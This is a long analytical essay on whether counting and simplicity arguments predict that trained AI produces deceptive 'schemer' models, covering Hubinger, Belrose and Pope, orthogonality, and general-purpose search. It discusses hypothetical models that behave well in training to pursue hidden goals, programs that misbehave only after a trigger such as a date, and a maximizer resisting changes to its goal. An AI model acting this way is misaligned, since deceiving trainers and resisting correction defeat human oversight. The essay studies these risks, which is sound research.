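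Belrose and Pope attack what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, in which there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer that gets high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason to think training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope reply that there also seem to be many ways to overfit, and that the hazy argument would have been just as wrong about overfitting.

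### Counting functions and counting programs

Hubinger answers that the overfitting argument counts functions when it should count programs. In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger illustrates this with an exercise about data points that lie on a line. The mistaken argument in the exercise is that there is only one way to implement the line but many ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else, so memorizing should have more total weight. According to Hubinger, the first claim is wrong because many different programs implement the line, including the shortest one with comments or other useless bits added.

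A further comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives an example in which a network can hold any program of one megabyte, or 8,000,000 bits. If the program is a lookup table and the training data takes up half of the space, the remaining bits can be anything, which gives 2^4,000,000 programs. If the program is a short algorithm of one kilobyte, 7,992,000 bits are free, which gives 2^7,992,000 programs. The lookup table's free bits can change what the program does on new data, so they produce an enormous number of different functions. The free bits of the short algorithm are only code comments, so all 2^7,992,000 programs compute the same function and are counted once by someone who counts functions.

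The rule for class weights gives the combined weight of the 10^430,096,561 functions in the addition example. Writing down one such function as a complete table takes L bits, or about 1.43 billion at 14.3 bits per answer. The logarithm of the number of functions, log2 N, is also about 1.43 billion. The difference, L - log2 N, is only about 14,200 bits, the number needed to specify the 992 training answers. If a program that really adds takes 500 bits, it outweighs all of the tables together by a factor of more than 2^13,000.

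Tables are not the only way to overfit, so we need a bound that covers every program. A program that gets at least half of all addition problems wrong has a probability of at most 2^-992 of correctly answering 992 training problems picked at random. The weights of all programs add up to at most one. So, averaged over the possible training sets, the programs that pass the training test but get at least half of all problems wrong have a total weight of at most 2^-992. The adding program alone has a weight of 2^-500. If we count programs, we should therefore expect a random program that passes to generalize at least well enough to get more than half of all problems right.

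This also answers a second parody in Belrose and Pope, about simplicity instead of counting. In it, an overfitting network could compute something very simple outside the training set, such as a constant, and would therefore be simpler than a network that generalizes. But the program also has to distinguish the training problems from the others, and for a random training set this takes many more bits than the constant saves. The bound above covers every such program.

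The prediction is much weaker for programs that rarely fail. Suppose we add a rule to the adding program that makes it print nonsense on 1% of problems. A given rule of this kind has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of affecting none of 992 random training problems, so the training data provides only about 14 bits of evidence against it. If the rule affects one problem in 10,000, that chance rises to nine in ten, and almost all that counts against the rule is its length. According to the comment that describes the one-megabyte programs, if a simple rule separates training from testing, there is no strong counting argument against programs that print nonsense only in testing. The bound requires the training problems to be a random sample of the problems that matter later, and a short rule such as "after a certain date" breaks that requirement.

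Hubinger's deceptive models are an extreme case because, by assumption, they do well on every training problem. The training data therefore does not reduce their weight, so the success of networks at adding numbers is little evidence against them. Belrose and Pope are right that counting functions leads to absurd results, and anyone who argued for deception by counting functions or treating all goals as equally likely should give up that argument. But the parallel between addition and deception does not extend to counting programs. Counting programs favours generalization in the addition example and could favour either side in the case of deception, depending on a and l.

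Hubinger says that the arguments were always about programs or parameter settings. The critics had some reason to think otherwise. One asked how there could be only one "saint" if many parameter settings compute exactly the same function, and Hubinger replied that the talk was explaining the argument at a very high level. There was some agreement about the diagnosis, since one reader recalled that an earlier draft of the essay had blamed the failure on counting functions instead of parameter settings. One of its two authors answered that reasoning from indifference is inappropriate in general, not just for functions.

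### The principle of indifference

Under the principle of indifference, we should give every possible outcome of a random process the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope think that both counting arguments rest on this principle and that it is false. It seems to work for coins and dice, but people make them to behave that way. Even there, the principle fails if we describe the outcomes in more detail. Applied to the three-dimensional orientation in which a die comes to rest, it implies that dice should often land on a corner. If we describe the outcomes in less detail, as an event either happening or not happening, the principle gives any event a probability of 50%. Belrose and Pope quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who writes that the dominant response to such paradoxes is probably to declare the principle false.

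The example with the thousand goals has the same problem. Suppose the only candidates are those thousand goals and the 10-bit goal. The 10-bit goal has a probability of one half if we are indifferent between the two classes, one in 1,001 if we are indifferent between goals, and one in 63.5 if we are indifferent between endings. Someone who knew nothing about how the program came about would have no good reason to prefer one of these divisions to the others.

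For a random program, though, we know that coin tosses make the endings equally likely. We aren't assuming this just because we lack a reason to favour any of them, so the paradoxes of indifference don't arise. They do arise if we apply the result to trained networks without showing that training resembles random sampling.

Belrose says that if the principle is invalid, the counting argument fails whatever one thinks about the nature of goals. That is true if the argument has nothing else to support its probabilities, but it does not follow if its probabilities come from a known or measured process.

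In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger and Belrose also disagreed about whether the coin-toss construction is a form of indifference. Belrose called the phrase "indifference over infinite bitstrings" a misnomer, because no probability distribution can give the same positive probability to each of infinitely many strings, and because a measure that gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs makes substantive assumptions about what is likely. Hubinger answered that the indifference applies to each bit the machine reads, which is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. Belrose knew the derivation and still did not want to call the result indifference, but allowed that the dispute might be about terminology.

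They describe the same distribution, and each gives part of the reason it favours short programs. Treating bits equally is not enough to produce that preference. If the machine always read all 20 bits after the core and assigned a different goal to every ending, the coin tosses would be just as fair, but each goal would have exactly one ending and none would be favoured. The 16 to 1 advantage in the running example arises because the machine stops reading after 10 bits in one case and after 14 in the other. The reference machine also determines which goal gets the shorter code. Belrose is therefore right that the construction contains a substantive assumption, and the coin tosses do not justify it.

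Belrose and Pope argue that if a simple hypothesis is one with a short description, and the language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely". An intuition that a goal is simple therefore doesn't show that it is probable. This is what we should expect if counting and measuring bits are the same operation. Someone who presents a counting argument for deception and then a simplicity argument has therefore not given two independent reasons. Hubinger acknowledges this in a talk, introducing an estimate of complexity as "a slightly more concrete version of essentially the same counting argument".

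Hubinger would prefer to count the parameter settings of actual networks, but thinks nobody understands networks well enough to do this effectively. The arithmetic with n, m, a and l is a substitute, and its conclusion depends on the n + m bits being the same for the aligned and the deceptive model. If the deceptive model needed a world model or search procedure that was five bits longer, its 16-to-1 advantage would become a 2-to-1 disadvantage.

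## Why competent programs might share one core

The argument assumes that, for most of the goals being compared, the shortest competent programs contain the same machinery and differ only in the goal specification. A general resemblance between the programs would not be enough, because a few extra bits of machinery can reverse the odds between two goals.

### What the premise adds to the orthogonality thesis

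The weak form of the orthogonality thesis says that for each goal, there is some capable agent that pursues it. The premise here is that one core will do for nearly every goal, which is a different claim but easily confused with the first. In *orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge, who thinks that separating goals from intelligence has drawbacks, takes the thesis to mean that the two "can be cleanly factored apart". A commenter replies that the usual thesis only says that, for any goal, some possible AI would try to achieve it. The weighting argument requires Millidge's version.

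Suppose the core of the running example works for the 10-bit goal but not for the 14-bit goal, which needs different machinery of 1,000,200 bits. An agent exists for each goal, so the weak form is still true. But the complete programs now differ by 204 bits, so the odds in favour of the first goal are 2^204 to 1, instead of the 16 to 1 that a shared core would give.

The strong form, read as a claim about code length, comes closer to the premise. But by the chain rule, K(c) + K(g|c*) is about the length of the shortest description of the core and goal together, whatever the core and goal are. The substantive claims are that one core c works for all the goals and that no goal has a much shorter program that doesn't use c. If the 14-bit goal also had a special-purpose program of 999,990 bits, it would be about a million times as probable as the 10-bit goal, even though the shared core could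 serve it too.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* supports the claim that one core is enough by describing an "Oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A much simpler AI with some goal G could ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then pick the best one for G. Together they would pursue G with the Oracle's level of intelligence. The Oracle and the questioning procedure are the same for every goal, so no goal requires more machinery than the two combined. Armstrong excludes goals too complicated to be usable, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. The argument doesn't rule out shorter programs for particular goals, as Armstrong only set out to show that the agents can exist.

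### Knowing the same world

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger treats the world model as equal across models because he assumes that training environments will eventually be so hard and varied that a model cannot do well without understanding the world, including what its trainers want. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to collect a gold coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right edge of the screen. Moving the coin around removes that shortcut. Hubinger argues that with enough corrections of this kind, every model that still does well has to know the same things, whether it is aligned or deceptive.

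Hubinger thinks that the deceptive model needs more computation for its deception, but not more code. A model that wants gold coins in the long run, and knows that it is in training, can work out while running that good behaviour is its best plan for now. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about curiosity. A paperclip maximizer doesn't need a separate desire to do science, as long as it can see that research will lead to more paperclips. If this is right, large differences in behaviour can come from a difference in the goal alone. Hubinger isn't sure that real models will fit his three-part division, but he uses it because it is concrete enough to analyse.

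There is also a theorem about world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider environments with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities and every state is reachable from every other. The agent accepts goals such as "visit these states in this order" or "complete one of these two sequences". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 - δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices alone are enough to estimate the probability p of any transition, with an error of at most

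√(2p(1 - p) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)))

For p = 1/2 and δ = 10%, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001.

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability when the agent pushes it. We ask the agent either to turn left now and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or to turn right now and have it open more than k times. A perfect agent chooses whichever is more likely. If it turns right when k is 29 and left when k is 30, we can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time. Repeating the test for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

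The procedure for extracting the model is the same for every agent, so a fixed program can compute the model from the agent's code. By the chain rule, the agent's description length is then about K(m) + K(a|m*), where m is the model and a is the agent. K(m) appears in the description length of every agent that is competent in the same environment, so it cancels when we compare those lengths, even if the agents store the model differently. It cancels only approximately, because the theorem allows small differences between the models.

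The method can work even when the agents are imperfect. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of them failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

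What the core must contain depends on how competence is tested. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) test agents on changes in the environment instead of new goals. They prove that an agent that adapts well to enough such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to these changes can require more knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, if two features of the world always change together, an agent can plan without knowing which one influences the other, but it needs to know once someone interferes with one of them.

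These theorems leave two gaps in the case for a shared core. First, the theorem about goals applies to an agent that accepts many goals on request, and a random program with a single built-in goal need not do so. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals about only the next step without any knowledge of the transition probabilities. Second, the theorem shows that the information is present but not how the agent uses it, so it doesn't settle whether two agents plan in the same way.

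### One planner for many goals

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, offers an argument about planning. By general-purpose search he means a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. One of his examples is finding a driving route from Los Angeles to Seattle. A simple version might work as follows:

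1. The program receives a map, a starting point and a destination.
2. It first solves an easier problem by ignoring the roads and measuring the straight-line distance to Seattle.
3. It uses this distance as a guide, and looks first at roads that lead closer to Seattle.
4. It splits the trip into smaller ones, such as Los Angeles to Sacramento and Sacramento to Seattle, and runs the same procedure on each of them.
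5. It joins the results into a complete route.

To get a route to Denver, we only have to change the destination. The program will calculate different distances, but the map, the procedure and the rule for calculating distances stay the same. Wentworth calls such a search retargetable. The fourth step gives a reason to expect this property even in a program with only one final goal. A planner that breaks problems into smaller ones has to keep switching its search to new subgoals.

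The general program may not be the shortest one if there is only one goal. Suppose the map has 1,024 towns with four roads each. A destination takes 10 bits, like the first goal in the running example. Listing every town's four neighbours takes 1,024 × 4 × 10 = 40,960 bits, and assume the search procedure takes another 4,000. A program that only drives to Seattle needs neither the map nor the search procedure. It needs only a table of which road to take from each town, at 2 bits per town, or 2,048 bits in total. The table is about 22 times shorter than the map and search procedure combined.

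Each additional destination requires another 2,048-bit table, while a program that has the map needs only 10 more bits. If nothing can be compressed further, the map and search procedure take fewer bits than the tables once there are at least 23 destinations. So compression favours a general mechanism only when there are enough different problems to solve.

Changing circumstances can provide those problems even if the destination never changes. With four roads per town, there are 2,048 roads in all. If any of them might be closed, there are 2^2,048 possible combinations of closures, far too many to store a table for each. The program with the map only has to cross out the closed roads and search again. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's essay, makes the general point that real-world agents often face situations for which they could not have memorized a response. Wentworth agreed that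 his argument had left this out. This point makes the case for a shared core much stronger for programs that pass a broad test than for programs that do one thing under fixed conditions.

Planners also rely on rules of thumb, and if these were different for every goal, the core would be too. Wentworth thinks they depend mostly on the environment. For someone with a full calendar who is planning a trip to the grocery store, it makes sense to choose a time first, because free time is scarce and there are plenty of stores. They can then pick a store near wherever they will be at that time. Frozen food has to go home quickly, which favours a time late in the day. Choosing the time first would work just as well for planning a workout or a meeting, but less well for a person with nothing else to do. According to Wentworth, this is because the same few constraints, such as time, money and the laws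 of physics, limit almost everything we might want to do in a given environment. A program can store rules of this kind once and use them for many goals. The rule about frozen food is useful for only some errands, however, so the argument makes it likely that the machinery overlaps heavily, but not that it is identical.

For random programs, the preference for compact mechanisms follows from the weight 2^-length. Wentworth extends it to trained networks by arguing that a mechanism that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, which makes it easier for training to find. Ivan Vendrov disputed this step in a comment, noting that training often penalizes large parameter values, which is not the same as preferring short descriptions. He also argued that if most parameters were free, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance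 fell sharply after a factor of about two. Another commenter replied that half the parameters being free would be a lot, and that free directions need not correspond to individual parameters that someone could delete. Vendrov did accept that general methods for producing rules of thumb are a strong reason to expect general search.

### Designs with a slot for the goal

In some designs, the goal is a separate part from the start. As Armstrong notes, if programmers build an agent that maximizes an explicit utility function (a rule that assigns a score to each outcome), they can replace that function with any other. The agent will then analyse data and compare plans in the same way, but in pursuit of a different goal.

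The best-known theoretical example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every program that fits its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent of this type by separate components, including its prior belief about the environment, its utility function, and its possible actions and observations. AIXI is the special case in which the prior favours short programs and the utility comes from a reward signal. We can change the utility function without changing the prior.

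AIXI is a mathematical definition, not a runnable program. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), it is only limit-computable, so a computer can approximate its choices more and more closely, but there may be no way to tell when it has reached them. AIXI-tl is a computable variant with limits on time and program length. Yudkowsky cautions that AIXI-tl can only care about functions of its own inputs, which limits what the example shows. It can pursue a high reward signal or a camera image of diamonds, but there is no simple way to make it pursue the diamonds themselves. In the version with rewards, the rewards come from outside the agent. Two copies with the same code could be rewarded for opposite things, so their goals would add no bits to the program.

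*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the reward with a utility function over the whole history of the agent's actions and observations, partly because a "modular and user-specifiable" utility function may be desirable for AI alignment. Almost any continuous function will do, where continuous roughly means that events in the very distant future make hardly any difference. Without this condition, there may be no best plan. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once and gets a reward of 1 - 1/t for pressing it at time t. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. The utility function puts the goal inside the agent, but the goal is still about actions and observations, so the problem with the diamonds remains.

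*Optimization, speculations on the X and only X problem*, a post on LessWrong, uses a fixed design to define what an optimizer is. It combines a structure like AIXI-tl with every possible utility function and weights the functions by simplicity. A program counts as an optimizer to the extent that this collection describes it better than the collection of all programs does. This closely resembles the weighting argument, but makes the shared core part of the definition. The post notes that such a collection leaves out AIs that care about a real object whose appearance someone could fake. It suggests substituting a better design if someone finds one.

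AIXI is also an example of a core that learns its world model from experience instead of starting with one. Such a core could be far shorter than a million bits, so random sampling would strongly favour it unless the competence test tightly limits running time and experience. All goals could still share this core, but the number of extra bits each one needs would change, which could completely change their ranking. A goal that takes 10 bits to pick out in a finished world model might take thousands if the core starts without one.

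Yudkowsky adds that researchers have described agents that can reason about and modify themselves, and that these designs also leave the choice of utility function open. As of 2017, the most advanced of them needed computing time that grew doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. Someone who denies orthogonality would have to argue that efficient versions are possible for some goals but not for others. Like the Oracle, these designs show that a general core is possible but not that the shortest competent programs use it, which limits their support for the weighting argument.

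### Changing the goal before or during a run

A design is separable at design time if a programmer can make a version for any goal by changing only the goal specification. A system is separable at run time if it can switch goals while running. People often switch tasks this way. Wentworth gives the example of a man whose job involved building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and moderating online debates.

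The weighting argument requires only that a program's goal and its capability machinery be separable when the program is designed. It compares the lengths of different programs, each with its own goal, and those lengths do not depend on whether the goals could change later. Armstrong likewise says he will not try to show that goals and intelligence can vary freely "in any dynamical sense".

Separability at run time is still useful evidence because it implies separability at design time. If a system accepts a 10-bit goal as input, a programmer can write those 10 bits into the code. Armstrong describes a cruder method, based on the observation that a person with a gun to their head will work on almost anything without becoming less intelligent. A programmer could take a capable agent that wants to survive and add a simple monitor that punishes it whenever it stops making progress towards a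 goal G. Only the monitor's instructions would depend on G.

A program whose goal is separate from its capability machinery might still be impossible to retarget once it is running. Yudkowsky argues that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would expect people to die as a result. By the same reasoning, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would resist any change to its goal, since the change would lead to fewer paperclips. But its designer could have put a different goal in the same place, and the program would have been nearly the same length.

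A commenter on the post about optimizers imagines "a very competent general intelligence with a slot for a goal" and notes that it is, in some sense, close to programs with completely unrelated goals. The post's author replied that closeness depends on the programming language, and that error correction or encryption could make the two programs' texts look very different. Description length handles error correction better than comparing the texts, because a short instruction can decode the program, replace the goal and encode it again. In a million-bit program, 20 bits are enough to specify where the goal is. Given one competent program with a replaceable goal, the shortest program for any other goal that fits the slot is therefore longer by at most 20 bits plus the lengths of the new goal and a fixed editing instruction. This rules out hundreds of thousands of extra bits beyond the new goal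 itself, but the bound is too loose to confirm a difference of four bits.

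## When the machinery depends on the goal

When two goals share a core, the core cancels out of the comparison and only the extra bits matter. But the core may already contain some of the information that a goal specification needs, or the shortest programs for different goals may use different machinery. Critics of the orthogonality thesis often raise these points together, but only the second undermines the formula for the weights. Shared information changes which goals need few extra bits. If the machinery differs, the core no longer cancels, and the formula can be wrong by an enormous factor.

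### Goals that reuse parts of the core

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor reads the strong form of the orthogonality thesis as the claim that an agent's code is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. Taylor thinks this is false, because a goal that reuses parts of the mind's architecture has a shorter description. For example, a mind might understand the world by building abstract algebraic structures and looking for analogies between them and what it observes. A goal about such structures could refer to definitions the mind already has, so it would take fewer extra bits than an equally complicated goal about something else.

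Suppose goal A takes 300 bits to describe from scratch, but the million-bit core already contains 280 of them. Goal B takes only 40 bits from scratch and shares nothing with the core. If we add each goal's full length to the core's, we get programs of 1,000,300 and 1,000,040 bits, which would make B more probable by a factor of 2^260. But A needs only 20 bits beyond the core, so the programs are actually 1,000,020 and 1,000,040 bits long, and A is about a million times as probable as B.

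So Taylor's argument refutes the use of K(c) + K(g), the length of the core plus the length of the goal. The derivation uses K(c) + K(g|c*), the length of the core plus the length of the goal given the core. The argument doesn't refute this, because the chain rule holds however much the two parts have in common.

Whether the argument also refutes the strong form depends on the wording. Yudkowsky says that the existence of an agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal. Reuse makes some goals shorter to specify than they would be from scratch, which adds no difficulty to any of them. This contradicts the thesis only if we read it, as Taylor does, to mean that the two lengths add up.

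No core can make the specification of every goal short. Fewer than 1,024 strings are shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than 1,024 goals can be specified with under 10 bits beyond the core, whatever the core contains. A core also cannot make a specification much longer than it would be from scratch, because a program can always include the full specification and not use the core.

The goals that take the fewest bits to specify are about things that a competent program has to represent anyway. A planner might keep track of how accurate its predictions are, how much money it has and how many options a plan leaves open. If it has 1,000 such internal quantities, about 10 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, so "keep as many options open as possible" could be a 10-bit goal. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* argues similarly that, among today's systems, an agent built to play games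 should be easy to direct toward gaining power and hard to direct toward friendly banter, while the reverse should hold for a chatbot. If so, which of these two goals takes fewer bits to specify could depend on the core.

### Smarter cores and different concepts

Taylor's other argument about shared information starts from the concepts an agent uses to state its goal. The natural way to write down a goal is to list the kinds of things that exist and then score arrangements of them. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic lists. Taylor concludes that intelligence and goals are correlated, because both depend on the agent's concepts. For instance, paperclips stand out most to a mind of roughly human intelligence. A much more capable mind might find them an odd category, and a much simpler one might not have the category at all. A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues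 that some goals don't fit into a world model that is too simple.

Suppose the core in the running example represents everyday objects, so that the paperclip goal takes 10 extra bits and some goal about quantum fields takes 200. A more advanced core represents the world as fields and has no separate concept of a paperclip, so the paperclip goal takes 200 extra bits and the field goal takes 10. If the competence test is so strict that only the advanced core passes, the odds change from 2^190 to 1 in favour of paperclips to 2^190 to 1 against. Intelligence and goals would therefore not be independent among randomly drawn competent programs. We can still calculate both sets of odds from K(g|c*), using the core that passes the test. For a mixture of cores, we take the weighted average from the original derivation.

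This example probably exaggerates the effect. A mind that thought only in terms of fields would struggle to find a shop, so a competent core is likely to keep everyday concepts alongside its physics. In a 2026 discussion of orthogonality, one commenter noted that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that people who stop believing in an all-powerful God sometimes do change their goals. The two examples are compatible because a goal about paintings refers to objects that remain in the student's model of the world, while a goal of pleasing God refers to something the former believer's model no longer includes.

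If the old concept is gone, the program needs a translation from the new concepts to the old ones. Taylor considers the known methods for this unsatisfying. The translation would be straightforward if the new model only added detail to the old one, because every new state would then correspond to an old state. But someone who learns that a house has more rooms than they thought, connected in different ways, has to distort the old floor plan to make it fit. There are many ways to do this, and Taylor suspects that choosing between them is a matter of preference rather than rationality.

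For an agent that is already running, there may therefore be nothing that determines what its old goal now requires. This is less of a problem for the weighting argument, because it compares finished programs, and each way of translating "paperclip" is a different specification with its own number of bits. But the problem returns if the core learns its world model from experience, because the specification then has to identify something in a model that doesn't exist yet.

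Taylor calls this position the obliqueness thesis. An orthogonal component of an agent would be independent of its intelligence, and a diagonal one would converge to a single point as intelligence increased. Taylor expects many components to be oblique, so that values change with intelligence but don't all converge. Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, but admits that it is unclear what this number means.

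One of Taylor's reasons concerns the form of a goal more than its content. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a little to swap a fruit for one it prefers. A trader can keep offering it these swaps until it has no money left. Taylor argues that very intelligent agents will tend to have consistent preferences for this reason, and less intelligent ones often won't. In the derivation, the competence test removes programs whose preferences make them fail in this way, without changing the ratios between the remaining goals.

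### A shorter program for one goal

Suppose a third goal takes 20 extra bits, so the general core and this goal make up a program of 1,000,020 bits, but a specialized program for the same goal takes only 999,900. The specialized program doesn't contain the general core, and changing a few bits at the end couldn't give it a different goal.

The specialized program is 120 bits (about 0.01%) shorter than the general version, which makes it 2^120 (about 10^36) times as probable. With the shared core, the 20-bit goal was 1,024 times less probable than the 10-bit goal, but with the specialized program it is 2^110 times more probable. The 16-to-1 ratio between the 10-bit and 14-bit goals is negligible by comparison.

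The chain rule still holds. We could even call the whole specialized program a core and say that its goal has no extra bits. But the other goals don't use that core, so its length doesn't cancel. To compare goals in this situation, we have to subtract what specialization saves:

weight of g ∝ 2^(-(extra bits of g - bits saved by specializing in g))

If the best specialized program saves 120 bits for every goal, the savings cancel and the odds between the first two goals are still 16 to 1. The odds change only if the savings differ between goals, but a difference of 10 bits changes them by a factor of about a thousand. The original ratio is roughly right only if the savings agree to within a bit or two in a million.

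Armstrong's idea of an agent working under threat limits how much program length can differ between goals. Suppose the specialized program is capable at many tasks and wants to survive. A monitor that punishes it for neglecting some other goal might take 500 bits, plus the length of that goal. With the monitor set to the 10-bit goal, the whole program has 1,000,410 bits. So if a monitor like this works, no other goal can have a disadvantage of more than about 500 bits plus its own length. That still allows astronomical odds, but it rules out much larger gaps. A program that is incompetent outside its speciality provides no such limit, because threatening it would not make it more versatile.

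Some goals seem to need special machinery. A commenter in the 2026 discussion gives the example of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime, and isn't sure whether any mind could do it. The goal is short, but a normal core can work out that 4 is 2 times 2, so the program would need extra code to protect the false belief and keep it from ruining the engineering. The general core doesn't include that code, so the length of the goal alone understates the program's length.

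### The cost of keeping goals separate

Millidge argues in *orthogonality is expensive* that we should expect specialization to be common. The essay contrasts two ways of building an agent that learns from rewards. A model-based planner has a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that scores them and a planner that picks the best plan. An engineer can replace any of the three without changing the others. A model-free agent doesn't plan, but learns directly which action to take in each situation, or how valuable each situation is. Its reward function shapes everything it learns, so the old policy may be useless if the rewards change.

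Engineers build model-free agents because planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation. Training a policy does most of this computation in advance, so the agent only has to look up the result. Some systems also learn no separate world model. Millidge's example is the original deep Q-learning work, in which a network learns only what helps it earn one particular reward. The network never learns information that would matter for other rewards, so nobody can recover that information from it later.

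Millidge argues that a fully flexible agent must learn and keep information that is useless for its current goal, in case it matters for another, and that it can't exploit regularities in the problems it actually faces. He therefore places real systems along a curve from specialists that need few resources to generalists that need many, and thinks the shape of this curve will influence whether the future contains a few general AI systems or a very large number of narrow ones.

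The essay is about agents that can switch goals while running. The weighting argument doesn't need that ability, and much of the reasoning also applies to programs with one fixed goal. Suppose 5,000 bits of the million-bit core are knowledge of music. If a program's only goal is to make paperclips and it can manage without music, leaving out this knowledge makes it 2^5,000 times as probable. A program whose goal is to compose symphonies can't save those bits. The difference in probability between the two goals would then depend almost entirely on what knowledge each program can do without.

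How serious this problem is depends on whether the knowledge is written into the program or learned later. If the program text contains a finished world model, the parts irrelevant to the goal add to the program's length. If the core is a short learning procedure, the composer and the paperclip maker can share it, and each learns what it needs after it starts running. Learning about music then takes memory and time but doesn't lengthen the program. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest against the version of the weighting argument in which the core is long and already contains a world model.

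### Limits on running time

Description length also ignores the main advantage of a model-free policy, which is speed. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) uses bogosort as an extreme example. Bogosort shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, and it is probably about the shortest sorting program there is. For a list of 20 items, it needs about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average, which would take 77 years at a billion shuffles per second. An ordinary sorting program is a little longer and needs fewer than 100 comparisons. Sampling programs at random with no time limit favours bogosort because it is shorter.

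The same preference helps the general core. A program that searches for a plan can be short because it works out the details while running. Vendrov points out that when computation is fixed, this search takes up time and memory that the program could have used to run a better policy. A deep network, for example, might have at most 50 steps to produce an answer. Vendrov thinks the best program under such a limit may be a loose collection of rules of thumb.

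We can add a time limit to the derivation by making it part of the competence test. In the earlier example, the map has 1,024 towns with four roads each. A program containing the map and a search procedure takes 44,960 bits, and naming any destination adds 10, so Seattle and Denver are equally probable goals. But if the program has to choose a road almost instantly, the search never finishes in time, and only programs with ready-made instructions pass. Suppose the instructions for Denver have no pattern and take 2,048 bits, or 2 per town, while for Seattle "go north" is right in all but 24 towns. Each exception takes 12 bits, 10 to name the town and 2 to name the road, for a total of 288. Seattle now takes 1,760 fewer bits than Denver, although the two names are equally long.

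With a strict deadline, then, a goal's weight depends on how easily the actions that achieve it can be compressed, and the number of bits needed to state the goal may hardly matter. A milder rule would penalize a program by one bit for each doubling of its running time. A planner that took a billion times longer than a specialized policy would lose only 30 bits, which shorter code could easily offset.

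Some designs fall in between. A commenter on Vendrov's essay expects capable systems to learn many rules of thumb and use them to make search more efficient. If 3,000 bits of these rules are useful only for one goal and 2,500 bits only for another, the 500-bit difference also belongs in the comparison, since extra bits have to include everything that is in the program because of its goal. Wentworth's arguments about shared rules of thumb give some reason to hope that most of these rules are not specific to one goal. The same goes for stored solutions to common subproblems, such as earning money or getting from one place to another.

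Vendrov and Wentworth partly disagree about what search is. Vendrov uses the word to mean evaluating many candidates and picking the best. The chess program AlphaZero does this with tens of thousands of positions before each move, but Vendrov thinks that AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, very likely does not. Wentworth replies that good problem-solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and that these methods work for many goals. On this view, a time limit can rule out brute force without ruling out general machinery. Vendrov also makes an exception for environments with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where a specialist has no shortcuts to learn.

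### What the competence test demands

The definition of a competent optimizer doesn't specify a test, and different tests select very different programs. Suppose a program passes if it reliably achieves its own goal, whatever that is. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees would then pass, and its program might be 300 bits long. That would make it 2^999,710 times as probable as the program with the million-bit core and the 10-bit goal. Almost every random program that passed would be something like a thermostat, with no general core.

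A harder test on a single task rules out thermostats but not specialists. For example, if the task is to drive to Seattle on an unchanging map, the short table of directions passes. Millidge's reasoning fits this kind of test very well, and the essay says specialization is a good trade-off for an agent that only has to do one task or a few similar ones.

Wentworth considers a different kind of test, in which a system meets a wide variety of problems. Ruthenis notes that if failure is fatal, such a test eliminates agents that can't deal with unfamiliar situations, rather than only adding to an existing bias towards general methods. In the derivation, the bias comes from the weight 2^-length and the elimination comes from the test, so a general program can be selected even if it is longer. Ruthenis adds that the pressure is stronger still if agents face entirely new environments, and suspects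 that human intelligence evolved this way.

We can estimate how varied the test has to be. Suppose the specialized program is 120 bits shorter than the general one but fails in 10% of situations, while the general program never fails. If the test consists of randomly chosen situations and one failure disqualifies a program, the specialized program's chance of passing is multiplied by 0.9 with each situation. After about 790 situations, this cancels the 2^120 advantage it gets from being shorter. If it fails in only 1% of situations, the test needs about 8,300. If it never fails in any situation the test could include, adding more situations won't help.

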